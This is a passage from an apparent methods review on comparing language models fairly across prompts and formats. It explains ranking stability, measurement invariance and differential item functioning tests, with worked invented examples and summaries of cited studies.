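| SQuAD, finding answers in a text (F1, %) | 3.4 | 0.93 | 2.7 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA, open clinical questions (out of 50) | 1.3 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

The MMLU ranking hardly changed, even though synonyms lowered scores by almost 8 points on average. A change that lowers most scores by similar amounts doesn't change their order. The other two rankings were less stable. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th with synonyms, and GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th when the sentence structure changed. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.87 means that about 6 or 7% of pairs of models changed places.

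Some of the lost points may be due to poor rewording. In the paper's example, the answer to a question about Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory. The synonym version offers "Ladder of necessities" instead, which might make even a student who knew the theory hesitate. Larger models lost more on MMLU, which Kostić and colleagues interpret as lower robustness, but models that score near chance have few points to lose.

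These rankings look far more stable than those of Sadjoli and colleagues, whose average tau of 0.23 means that nearly four in ten pairs changed places. The choice of models probably explains part of the difference. Kostić and colleagues ranked models with between 0.3 and 235 billion parameters, and no rewording is likely to lift the smallest above the largest. Many of Sadjoli and colleagues' models had similar scores, and each ran with its own optimized prompt. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows both patterns. Across three prompts, some of its 15 models moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking, but the top and bottom groups stayed apart. The typical model's score varied by 0.034 between prompts, while the best and worst models differed by 0.242. Scores in the middle of the ranking were so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 was enough to move a model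 several places.

So changing the prompt usually doesn't change the ranking when the gaps between models are much larger than the effect of the prompt. But this evidence doesn't extend to comparisons across training histories. Kostić and colleagues included no base models, and switching between completion and chat format can affect a base model much more than substituting a synonym affects a tuned one.

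### Reporting a range or a quantile

An average over prompts can hide a serious weakness. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review of work on prompt sensitivity, the older model Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with its worst prompt, about 45 points below its best. Reporting the lowest and highest scores would reveal the weakness, but the range tends to grow as an evaluator adds prompts, so it can be compared only between models tested on the same prompts. Quantiles depend less on the number of prompts.

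PromptEval's developers match the quantiles to different users. The 95% quantile approximates what an expert in prompting could achieve, the median is typical performance, and the 5% quantile is relevant to a consumer product whose users know nothing about prompting. In an invented example, the better model depends on which of these the evaluator needs:

| Score (%) | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
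|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48 | 66 | 72 |
| Model B | 60 | 64 | 68 |
| A's lead | −12 | +2 | +4 |

Each lead in this table may compare two different prompts, because a prompt that ranks near the bottom for one model can rank near the top for the other. If both models will receive the same prompts, the evaluator should also calculate the lead on each template and report the distribution. A median lead of 2 points means much less if B is ahead on 40 of the 100 templates than if it is ahead on 5.

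A developer's single published score is easier to interpret alongside the model's scores with other plausible prompts. *One prompt is not enough* found that most of the embedding models it tested had published scores above their median across prompts. Developers may not have intended this, since it can happen when they report the score from the prompt that worked best during development. The study also calculated that any of the six models, including the one that normally came last, could rank first if it were given its best prompts and its rivals were given their worst.

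## Statistical tests for measurement invariance and DIF

Well-chosen prompts and careful scoring remove many causes of an unfair comparison, but they don't show that measurement invariance holds. Psychometricians have developed statistical methods to test for it, mainly in questionnaires and school exams. Factor analysis suits items with graded scores, such as ratings from 1 to 7, while most DIF methods were built for items scored right or wrong. Researchers have begun to use both on language models, but the logic is easier to follow with human test-takers.

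### The factor model

Factor analysis describes a person's score on each item with a straight line:

x = intercept + loading × trait + error

Here x is the score on one item. The intercept is the expected score of someone whose trait is zero. Since a trait has no natural zero, researchers usually set zero at one group's average. The loading is the number of points the expected score rises for each extra unit of the trait. The error covers everything else that affects the answer and averages to zero. If a mathematics problem marked out of 10 has an intercept of 5 and a loading of 2, a student one unit above that average should score about 7.

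To test invariance, researchers fit this model to all the items in both groups at once and require the groups to have progressively more in common. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig et al., 2023) describes four levels of invariance, which go back to Meredith's work. Each level adds to the requirements of the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers may then compare |
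|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | Nothing yet |
| Metric, or weak | The loadings | How the trait varies with other variables, such as age |
| Scalar, or strong | The intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | The spread of the errors | No further comparisons of the trait itself |

Suppose metric invariance fails because the problem has a loading of 2 in one group and 1 in the other. If tutoring raises mathematical skill equally in both groups, it will raise scores on this problem twice as much in the first. A researcher who assumed equal loadings would wrongly conclude that tutoring worked better there.

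Comparing averages requires the scalar level. Errors average out to zero, so a group's average score on an item is its intercept plus the loading times its average trait. With equal loadings, the difference between two groups is:

gap in average score = gap in intercepts + loading × gap in average trait

If the loading is 2 and the intercepts are 5 and 4, two equally skilled groups will differ by one point. Anyone who assumes equal intercepts would mistake that point for a half-unit difference in skill. If the group with the lower intercept were half a unit more skilled, the two groups would tie. Metric invariance can't rule out either error, because it requires equal loadings but not equal intercepts.

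Leitgöb and colleagues report that most applied studies don't test strict invariance, because comparisons of average traits don't need it. Meredith's full definition requires strict invariance, because in his example of selection by test score, the groups have unequal chances of selection when errors are more widely spread in one group.

### Deciding whether a level holds

Researchers start with the configural model, which lets each group have its own loadings and intercepts. *Comparing RMSEA-Based Indices for Assessing Measurement Invariance in Confirmatory Factor Models* (2023) explains that they can't go on to the other levels of invariance if this model fits badly. If it fits, they make the loadings equal across groups, fit the model again, and then do the same with the intercepts. Each restriction makes the fit at least slightly worse, so they have to decide how large a decline to accept.

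The traditional answer is a chi-square difference test. Chi-square (χ²) measures how far the data depart from what the model predicts, and the test asks whether it has risen by more than chance would explain. In a large sample, even a trivial difference between groups becomes statistically significant. Researchers therefore often use the comparative fit index (CFI) instead:

CFI = 1 − (χ² of the model − its df) / (χ² of the baseline − its df)

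The baseline is a model in which the items are uncorrelated. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of averages, variances and covariances in the data minus the number of quantities the model estimates. A CFI of 1 means a very good fit. By a common rule, a level of invariance fails if the CFI drops by more than about 0.01 from the previous level.

In an invented example, two groups answer six items, and χ² minus df is 1,500 for the baseline.

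| Model | χ² | df | CFI | Change from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 33 | 18 | 0.990 | |
| Metric | 41 | 23 | 0.988 | Configural: −0.002 |
| Scalar | 88 | 28 | 0.960 | Metric: −0.028 |
| Scalar, except for one intercept | 50 | 27 | 0.985 | Metric: −0.003 |

The loadings pass and the intercepts fail, so the researcher can't yet compare the groups' averages.

Other indices have their own cut-offs. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* (2025), a study of a dental questionnaire for children, also allowed a change of 0.015 in RMSEA, which measures misfit per degree of freedom. For SRMR, which measures the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations, it allowed 0.030 at the metric level and 0.010 at the scalar level. According to the study, there is no consensus on the best indices or cut-offs, so researchers should choose theirs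 before seeing the results and report the values as well as the conclusion. Leitgöb and colleagues refer readers to a 2016 guide by Putnick and Bornstein for the whole procedure.

All these rules measure changes from the configural model, which may itself be wrong. If it assumes one trait but the items measure two, finding equal loadings on that one trait is not much use. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that factor analysts have long neglected to test the configural model properly, and that many invariance studies are deficient as a result.

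### Partial and approximate invariance

Full invariance rarely holds in survey data, so researchers often accept partial invariance, in which some items have the same parameters in every group and the rest may differ. In the last row of the table, one item has a separate intercept in each group, and the model fits almost as well as the metric model. The other five items determine the difference between the groups' averages.

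Some methodologists consider two items with equal loadings and intercepts enough for comparing groups. One item is not enough, because a researcher can always define the scale so that a single item behaves identically in both groups, and no other item would then confirm that choice. Leitgöb and colleagues report mixed evidence on the two-item minimum. A few studies found partial invariance insufficient for comparing groups, while a detailed simulation from 2019 found that it worked well under various conditions.

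Another option is to let every parameter differ slightly between groups. In the Bayesian version, the researcher specifies in advance how large these differences are likely to be. For example, a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 0.01 puts about 95% of them between −0.2 and 0.2. This works best when there are many small differences that cancel each other out. A large or systematic difference biases the estimates for the other items. A related method, alignment, estimates the group means by assuming that most parameters are equal and a few are not.

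None of these methods can detect a bias that affects every item in proportion to its loading. Suppose three items have loadings of 1, 2 and 1, and unfamiliar wording lowers one group's intercepts by 0.5, 1 and 0.5. A model with equal intercepts and an average trait that is 0.5 units lower in that group makes the same predictions. The items would pass the scalar test, and the researcher would mistake a difference in familiarity with the wording for a difference in skill. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the test, such as an experiment that randomly assigns students to different wordings.

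### Item response theory

A straight line is a poor description of items that are either right or wrong, because it eventually predicts a chance of success above 100% or below zero. Item response theory uses an S-shaped curve instead. Its one-parameter form is the Rasch model, which PromptEval applies to prompt templates. In that model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between a person's ability, θ (theta), and the item's difficulty, b. The two-parameter form adds the item's discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

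P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Setting a to 1 gives the Rasch model. A person whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly if a is 1 and an 88% chance if a is 2. The higher an item's discrimination, the better it separates people just above its difficulty from people just below it.

Discrimination corresponds to the loading in the factor model, and difficulty corresponds to the intercept. An item is free of DIF if its curve is the same in both groups. If only the difficulty differs, one group has the advantage at every level of ability, which is called uniform DIF. If the discrimination differs, the size of the advantage changes with ability, and the advantage may switch from one group to the other, which is called non-uniform DIF. In the following invented item, the difficulty is zero for both groups.

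| Ability | Group with a = 2 | Group with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% correct | 38% correct |
| 0 | 50% correct | 50% correct |
| 1 | 88% correct | 62% correct |

The item favors the second group among weaker students and the first group among stronger ones. On average across all three levels, both groups get it right half the time.

### Matching before comparing

Most DIF studies compare a focal group, often a minority whose treatment is in question, with a reference group. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes DIF from impact, which is the overall difference in how the two groups perform on an item. Impact may simply mean that one group knows more. To detect DIF, an analyst must first match people on the trait being measured, usually by stratifying them by total test score.

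Suppose 120 reference and 120 focal students answer an item, and the analyst sorts them into three strata.

| Stratum | Reference, right / wrong | Focal, right / wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low total score | 20 / 20 | 10 / 30 | 3.00 |
| Middle total score | 28 / 12 | 18 / 22 | 2.85 |
| High total score | 36 / 4 | 30 / 10 | 3.00 |

The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. In the low stratum, they are 20/20, or 1, for the reference group and 10/30, or 1/3, for the focal group. The odds ratio is therefore 3.

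Without matching, the analyst would see only that 70% of the reference group and 48.3% of the focal group answered correctly, and a difference in ability could explain that entire 21.7-point gap. Matching rules out that explanation in this example, because each group has 40 students in every stratum and the focal group does worse in all three.

With other numbers of students, the raw gap would be misleading. Suppose an item has no DIF, and 50%, 70% and 90% of students in the low, middle and high strata answer it correctly, whatever their group. If the reference group has 20, 40 and 60 students in those strata and the focal group has 60, 40 and 20, then 76.7% of the reference group and 63.3% of the focal group answer correctly. The raw gap of 13 points comes entirely from how the two groups are distributed across the strata.

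Matching can also reveal DIF that overall success rates do not show. For example, suppose the success rates in the table stay the same, but the three strata contain 80, 20 and 20 reference students and 20, 20 and 80 focal students. Overall, 60% of the reference group and 61.7% of the focal group answer correctly, although focal students are still 15 to 25 percentage points behind reference students with similar total scores.

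### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines the strata into one odds ratio. Medical statisticians devised it in 1959, and Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied it to test items. For each stratum, the analyst multiplies the reference group's right answers by the focal group's wrong ones and divides by the number of students in the stratum, here 80. The sum of these figures goes on top. The figures underneath use the reference group's wrong answers and the focal group's right ones:

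Common odds ratio = (600/80 + 616/80 + 360/80) / (200/80 + 216/80 + 120/80) = 19.7 / 6.7 = 2.94

At the same total score, a reference student's odds of answering correctly are almost three times a focal student's. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no DIF of the kind this test detects.

The significance test compares the reference group's right answers with the number expected if group made no difference. Both groups are equally large in each stratum, so the reference group should have half of the right answers in each, or 15 + 23 + 33 = 71 in total. It has 84, which gives a chi-square of about 12.4 with one degree of freedom, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

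The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs large American admissions tests, converts the odds ratio to its own scale of item difficulty:

−2.35 × ln(2.94) = −2.53

A negative value means the item is harder for the focal group. ETS calls DIF negligible (category A) if the absolute value is less than 1 or the value does not differ significantly from zero. It calls DIF large (category C) if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. Everything else is category B. The invented item has a 95% confidence interval from about −3.9 to −1.2, so it belongs in category C.

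With half as many students in every cell, the estimate would still be −2.53, but its magnitude would no longer be significantly greater than 1, so the item would drop to category B. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule for category C often has low detection rates even in large samples. A test with no category C items may therefore still contain items with large DIF.

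Odds ratios are hard to picture, so Dorans and Holland also describe DIF in percentage points, using a method called standardization. The analyst averages the gaps from each stratum, giving more weight to strata with more focal students. For the invented item, the gaps are 25, 25 and 15 points, and the average is 21.7. This equals the raw gap only because both groups are spread evenly over the strata.

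The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF completely. For the item whose curves cross, the odds ratio is about 4.5 at an ability of 1 and 0.22 at an ability of −1. With equal numbers of students at each level, the common odds ratio is exactly 1. Rogers and Swaminathan (1993) point out in *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* that the test was not designed for this kind of DIF.

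Matching on total scores can also make items appear to have DIF when none do. Total scores contain chance errors, so if one group is more able on average, its members with a score of 12 tend to be slightly more able than members of the other group with the same score. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) reports that Holland and Thayer showed this causes no false DIF under the Rasch model if the total includes the item being tested. That guarantee doesn't extend to items that differ in discrimination.

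### Logistic regression

Swaminathan and Rogers introduced a test in 1990 that can detect both kinds of DIF. It predicts the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

ln(odds) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × group + β₃ × score × group

The analyst codes the reference group as 0 and the focal group as 1, then fits the equation with the score alone, with group added, and with the product of score and group also added. If adding group clearly improves the fit, the item has uniform DIF. If adding the product improves it further, the effect of group depends on the score, and the DIF is non-uniform. Stata's *diflogistic* command runs both tests on a whole set of items.

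For the invented item, with the strata coded −1, 0 and 1, β₂ is about −1.08, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.94, the same as the Mantel-Haenszel result. Adding the group improves the fit by a chi-square of 13.8. The estimate of β₃ is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.38, so there is no sign of non-uniform DIF.

*Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF* compared three methods in simulations of 384 conditions, which varied in sample size, the share of items with DIF, and other features. Logistic regression was as effective at detecting nonuniform DIF as SIBTEST, a method made specifically for studying item bias.

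With thousands of test-takers, all these tests flag differences too small to matter, so analysts also need an effect size. A common one for logistic regression is the increase in R² from adding group and the product to the equation. R² is roughly the share of the variation in answers that the equation explains. Analysts disagree about the cut-offs for this increase. In one widely used set, moderate DIF starts at 0.035 and large DIF at 0.07, while in another they start at 0.13 and 0.26. The invented item's increase is about 0.065 by Nagelkerke's version of R², which is moderate by the first set and negligible by the second. The same item has large DIF on the ETS scale. Labels such as "large" or "negligible" are therefore hard to interpret without the odds ratio or the gap in percentage points.

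### The likelihood-ratio test and anchor items

The methods so far match people on an observed score. The likelihood-ratio test instead uses item response theory to estimate the trait itself. The analyst fits the data twice, first with the studied item's difficulty and discrimination the same in both groups and then with separate values for each group. The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the answers that people actually gave. The test statistic is:

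G² = 2 × (log-likelihood with separate values − log-likelihood with equal values)

With two parameters free to differ, a G² above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. The analyst can then free one parameter at a time to see whether the DIF is uniform.

Comparing an item's difficulty between the two groups requires a common scale. Anchor items, which the analyst assumes to be free of DIF, provide this scale. The choice of anchors can completely change the result. Suppose five items follow the Rasch model and the data fit the following two descriptions equally well.

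| Anchor | Extra difficulty for the focal group, items 1 to 4 | Extra difficulty, item 5 | Focal group's average ability, relative to the reference group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 to 4 | 0 | 1 | Equal |
| Item 5 | −1 | 0 | 1 unit lower |

Both rows predict the same chance of success for every person on every item, because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. The data show that item 5 behaves differently from the other four, but not which items are fair. Most analysts would prefer the first row because they assume that most items are fair. That assumption fails if something affects most of the test, such as instructions that one group finds hard to follow.

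Experts can choose anchor items based on content, or analysts can use the items that show the least DIF in a preliminary analysis. An anchor set that includes items with DIF makes other items look as if they have DIF when they don't, so it is safer to repeat the analysis with different anchors and check whether the same items are flagged.

Matching on a total score raises the same problem, since the total is in effect an anchor made of every item. Suppose 5 of 20 items have DIF that lowers a focal student's chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. Focal students then lose one point on average. A focal student with a total of 12 has roughly the ability of a reference student with 13, so the analysis underestimates the DIF in the five items and makes the other fifteen appear to favor the focal group.

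Purification tries to correct this. The analyst:

1. matches people on the total score and tests every item;
2. removes the flagged items from the total;
3. matches people on the shorter total and tests every item again, adding the studied item back in if it was removed;
4. repeats this until the same items are flagged twice running.

*An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures* (Zwick, Ye and Isham, 2013) found in simulations that purification is not always an improvement. Zwick's 2012 review concludes that purification improves DIF detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction but can reduce detection when the DIF is balanced. Balanced DIF largely cancels out in the total score, so removing the flagged items mainly makes the matching score less reliable, because it is based on fewer items. The review recommends purification when nothing is known about the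 likely pattern of DIF.

### What a flagged item proves

If an analyst tests 60 items that have no DIF at the 5% level, about three will be flagged by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organization ACT, warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable proportion of the flags could be errors. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but miss more items with real DIF. Comparing more groups increases the number of false flags because each item needs more tests. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026) develops a method for dozens of groups that estimates all the differences together and shrinks the unimportant ones to zero.

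An item can show real DIF without being biased. *Differential Item Functioning*, an online tutorial on these methods, calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias. DIF is a statistical difference between matched groups, while bias is a judgment that the cause of the difference is irrelevant to what the test should measure. Suppose a mathematics item about fractions is harder for students from one region than for others with the same total score. If their schools spent less time on fractions, the item correctly reflects a gap in their mathematics. The item could also produce the same statistics because it describes a sport that few of them know, and it would then be biased, because knowledge of the sport isn't part of mathematics.

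To choose between such explanations, testers have experts review the item and look for a feature it shares with other flagged items. They can also test a suspected feature with a randomized experiment, as Sato and colleagues did with complex wording. Even if the feature is the cause, the experts must still decide whether it belongs in the test. Deleting every flagged item without this step could make the test worse. In the schools example, it would remove fractions and hide what the students had not been taught.

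## Applying invariance tests to language models

An evaluator can run invariance tests on language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark question as an item, and grouping the models by training history. But a differential item functioning (DIF) test can miss a format effect completely, even when the format accounts for the whole difference between two groups' average scores.

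### A penalty that is the same on every item

Suppose base models and instruction-tuned models answer medical questions in chat format, and their answers follow the Rasch model with one extra term:

logit P = ability − difficulty − format penalty

Logit P is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Ability varies between models, difficulty varies between questions, and the penalty is what chat format costs a whole group. If the penalty is 1 for base models on every question and 0 for tuned models, the formula for a base model becomes:

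logit P = ability − difficulty − 1 = (ability − 1) − difficulty

The last expression also describes a model with no penalty whose ability is one unit lower. Both models have the same chance of success on every question, so no amount of data from this test can distinguish them.

| Difficulty of the question | Base model, ability 1, penalty 1 | Tuned model, ability 0, no penalty | Tuned model, ability 1, no penalty |
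|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 50% |

An evaluator who matches models by total score or estimated ability would compare the base model with the tuned model in the third column, which has less medical knowledge, and find no DIF. The fair match is the model in the last column, but the evaluator can't identify it from the answers. The evaluator would conclude that the test is fair and that base models have less medical knowledge.

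Wallin and Huang's 2026 review *Differential Item Functioning* derives the same limit for items that differ in discrimination, where a penalty proportional to each item's discrimination cannot be detected. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) adds that, in a standard DIF model with at least three items and very large groups, this shift is the only thing that cannot be determined from the data. A single question known to be unaffected by the format would be enough to determine the shift, but no such question exists if the format affects every question.

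DIF tests can find items that the format hurts more than others. Suppose the format's penalties on five questions are 1, 1, 1, 1.6 and 1.8. An evaluator can tell from the data that the fifth penalty is 0.8 larger than the first, but how much of the loss they attribute to ability depends on their assumptions.

| | DIF in items 1 to 5 | Apparent loss of ability |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 1, 1, 1, 1.6, 1.8 | 0 |
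| Estimate if most items are assumed fair | 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 1 |
| Estimate if item 5 is the anchor | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2, 0 | 1.8 |

All three rows predict the same answers. The usual assumption that most items are fair is hard to defend when the chat template is unfamiliar, because the template surrounds every question.

Invariance tests can still detect some general format problems, though. If a base model fails to give a letter one time in five, whatever the question, a 90% chance of success falls to 72% and a 20% chance falls to 16%. On the logit scale, these are losses of 1.25 and 0.27. After matching, easy questions would look unfair to base models and hard ones to tuned models. An evaluator who sees this pattern should check how often each model answers at all.

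In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) report a real case of a large gap without DIF. They analysed 81 models' answers to HarmBench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open models 0.507, but no item showed DIF between the two groups. The closed models may really refuse more consistently, but a format or scoring problem that lowered the open models' chances about equally on every item would have produced the same result.

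### Testing every model in every format

A better design gives the same models the same questions in several formats. The evaluator then fits a logistic regression in which the terms on the right are subtracted or added according to sign conventions:

logit P = model − item − format − (model by format) − (item by format)

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Model | How well a model does overall |
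| Item | How hard a question is overall |
| Format | How much harder a format makes the test for all models |
| Model by format | How much more the format costs one model than the others |
| Item by format | How much more the format affects one question than the others |

A model's knowledge doesn't change between two prompts, so comparing a model with itself removes ability from the calculation. The average model-by-format term among base models, minus the average among tuned models, estimates how differently the format affects the two groups. The evaluator can add a term for the combination of group, item and format to find individual questions where this difference is unusually large.

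The regression still can't show which format reveals a model's true ability. In an invented example, a base model's apparent ability is 1 in completion format and −1 in chat, while a tuned model's is 0.5 and 1. The tuned model's lead is −0.5 in completion and 2 in chat, so the interaction is 2.5. Two accounts of these numbers fit equally well:

| | Base model's ability | Tuned model's ability | Explanation of the base model's scores |
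|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 1 | 1 | Chat format costs it 2 units |
| Second account | −1 | 1 | Completion format gives it 2 units of help |

In the first account the models have equal medical knowledge, and in the second the tuned model has much more. The second could be true if the base model learned some medicine from the worked examples in the completion prompt. Statistical software usually makes each model's format effects sum to zero, which removes the need to choose between the accounts. Ability then means average performance over the formats in the experiment.

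Control questions can supply some of the missing evidence. An evaluator could state the correct letter in the question and ask the model to repeat it in the required format. Failures on such questions can't come from ignorance of medicine. However, they would miss part of the format's effect on scores if the format also made it harder to reason about real questions.

*RBCorr* (2026), a study of models' preferences for particular answers, has a design suited to comparing models with different training histories. It tests six base models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 families and the instruction-tuned version of each. The researchers used three prompt formats: the question alone, the question after a one-line instruction, and the question after the instruction and two worked examples. They omitted the question-only format for some datasets because the question made no sense without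 an instruction.

Repeating each prompt helps separate format effects from random variation in the output. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) crossed 11 ways of presenting the answer options with two orders for the fields in a JSON reply, and ran each of the 22 combinations five times. On the fairness benchmarks it examined, these choices accounted for most of the variation in scores. In several categories, a model's apparent bias changed direction between combinations.

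### PrismEval

The largest crossed dataset of this kind comes from Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*. They took 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets and varied five features of the prompt:

| Feature | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| Labels of the options, such as letters or Roman numerals | 6 |
| Separator between the options | 7 |
| Order of the options | 6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 13 |
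| Worked examples (none or five) | 2 |

Multiplying these gives 6,552 possible prompts per question. The researchers tested five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families. They excluded closed models partly because companies may alter a prompt before the model receives it. One model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text, ranged from 1% to 99%. Option order may explain much of that range. One order always put the correct answer first, so a model that always chose the first option would score 100% on those prompts.

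The 2026 University of Washington dissertation *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* introduces PrismEval, a method for analysing such data, and applies it to the five models' answers under 6,005 prompt configurations. It treats each configuration as a group, as a DIF analysis of people might treat each country. Unlike countries, prompts can number in the thousands and can change both how hard a task is and how capable the model is.

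PrismEval therefore estimates a main effect for each prompt feature, such as the separator, rather than a separate difficulty for every question under every prompt. It assigns the remaining variation to random item effects, which capture cases where a particular combination of features makes a particular task unusually hard or easy.

The estimator is a regularized form of Gaussian variational expectation-maximization. Expectation-maximization alternates between estimating the hidden quantities, such as ability, from the model's current parameters and updating the parameters to fit those estimates. The Gaussian variational version approximates the uncertainty about the hidden quantities with normal distributions, which makes the calculation feasible for thousands of groups. Regularization penalizes large effects, so that small, noisy ones shrink. In simulations, the estimator recovered the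 true parameters accurately when there were enough prompt configurations.

The analysis found that scores depended strongly on the prompt, that some models were systematically more sensitive to it than others, and that only a few tasks had unusual shifts in difficulty. The dissertation attributes those shifts to ambiguity in the tasks. If most of the prompts' influence is spread across tasks, an ordinary DIF test would flag a few ambiguous tasks and miss most of that influence.

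PrismEval's results aren't enough to compare training histories, because five models are too few to represent even two groups and none of the five features switches between completion and chat format. The results do show that the analysis is practical with thousands of prompts.

### A DIF analysis of translated benchmarks

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2026) shows how to run a DIF analysis when the same models answer every version of a test. It tested about 100 instruction-tuned models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on two translated benchmarks: MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and a 400-question selection from Global MMLU in seven languages.

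The groups in this analysis are the language versions. Because the researchers could not assume equal ability across languages, they used anchor items:

1. They fitted a Rasch model to each language version and ranked the items by difficulty.
2. They chose as anchors the quarter of items whose ranks varied least between languages.
3. They used the anchors to put each language's difficulties on the English scale.
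4. They calculated how far the difficulty of every other item still differed from English, and tested whether the difference was significant.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with significant DIF, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Mean shift in difficulty | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

A shift of 1.14 logits is large enough to lower a 50% chance of success to 24%. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

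These percentages exclude the anchors, which the researchers selected for stability. Counting the anchors as free of DIF would lower the rates to about 36% and 24% of all items. The significance tests may also be too lenient, because the models came from a public leaderboard that lists many variants of the same parent models.

The study concludes that the instability comes from particular items rather than from a language as a whole, and that retranslating or removing those items could in principle fix it. The test only partly supports the first claim. It shows that some items shift more than others, but it can't rule out a general effect as well, because putting each language on the English scale removes any effect that a language has on all items equally.

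An evaluator could apply the same procedure to completion and chat formats instead of two languages. The anchors would be questions that have the same difficulty rank in both formats. The flagged questions would be worth reading, but a question that keeps its rank may still be much harder in chat format.

### Finding patterns without naming the groups

A DIF test can only compare groups that the evaluator has thought to define. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, use a latent space item response model, which looks for patterns first:

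logit P = ability + easiness − distance

The method places every model and every question on a map. The closer a model is to a question, the better it does on that question relative to what its ability and the question's easiness would predict. Questions that favor the same models end up near each other, and the evaluator looks for what those questions have in common.

The researchers mapped 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Within many tasks, neighbouring questions on the map shared a correct answer. One task, Web of Lies, has 122 questions whose answer is "Yes" and 128 whose answer is "No". A model called BgGPT got every "Yes" question right and every "No" question wrong, as it would if it always answered "Yes". Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the opposite. The two models would look about equally good if compared by total score.

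Luo and colleagues then added a term for each model's tendency to do better when a particular answer is correct. Two models, versions of Phi-3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, differed by 14 correct answers, but on 2,158 questions one was right and the other wrong. Leaving the answer term out of their scores moved the Phi model from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. The median change across all models was 61 places.

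A second experiment, with 18 models and 2,399 questions from four benchmarks, gives reason for caution about treating the adjusted ranking as the fair one. The researchers scored either the likelihood of each option's label, such as "(B)", or the likelihood of its full text. With the prompt unchanged, scoring labels made questions with the same correct answer cluster more closely on the map, so the scoring method caused part of the pattern. If the answer term captured only this distortion, removing it should have brought the label-based ranking closer to the text-based one.

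In the main comparison of 17 models, the statistical correction lowered the rank correlation with full-text scoring from 0.98 to 0.88 instead of raising it. Full-text scoring isn't necessarily the correct standard, and option length affected it, but the result shows that a statistical correction can't replace testing in the format of interest. Luo and colleagues conclude that preferring one ranking requires a stated target, such as performance under deployment conditions. Only one of the 18 models was a base model, so the experiment provides little evidence about differences between training histories.

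### Small groups of related models

School tests have thousands of test-takers, while a comparison of models may have only a dozen per group. Stewart and colleagues also tested for DIF between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. With groups that small, pass rates on an item would have to differ by about 36 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, even before matching or correcting for testing 398 items. If such a study flags no items, that is only weak evidence that the test is fair.

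Researchers can create more test-takers by asking one model to play many people. Zhang and Ma (2026) did this in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* to compare simulated people with the real people they imitated. None of their comparisons on a personality questionnaire reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings. The method suits that purpose, but all the personas played by one model share one training history.

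Models that share a parent are not independent either, because they inherit many of the same strengths and gaps. A standard formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of the cost:

Effective number of models = n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Thirty models from three families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between members of a family, provide about as much information as 5.5 independent models. A test for differential item functioning (DIF) that treats them as 30 independent models will produce too many false flags. Stewart and colleagues warn that shared training within each company may have inflated the DIF they found.

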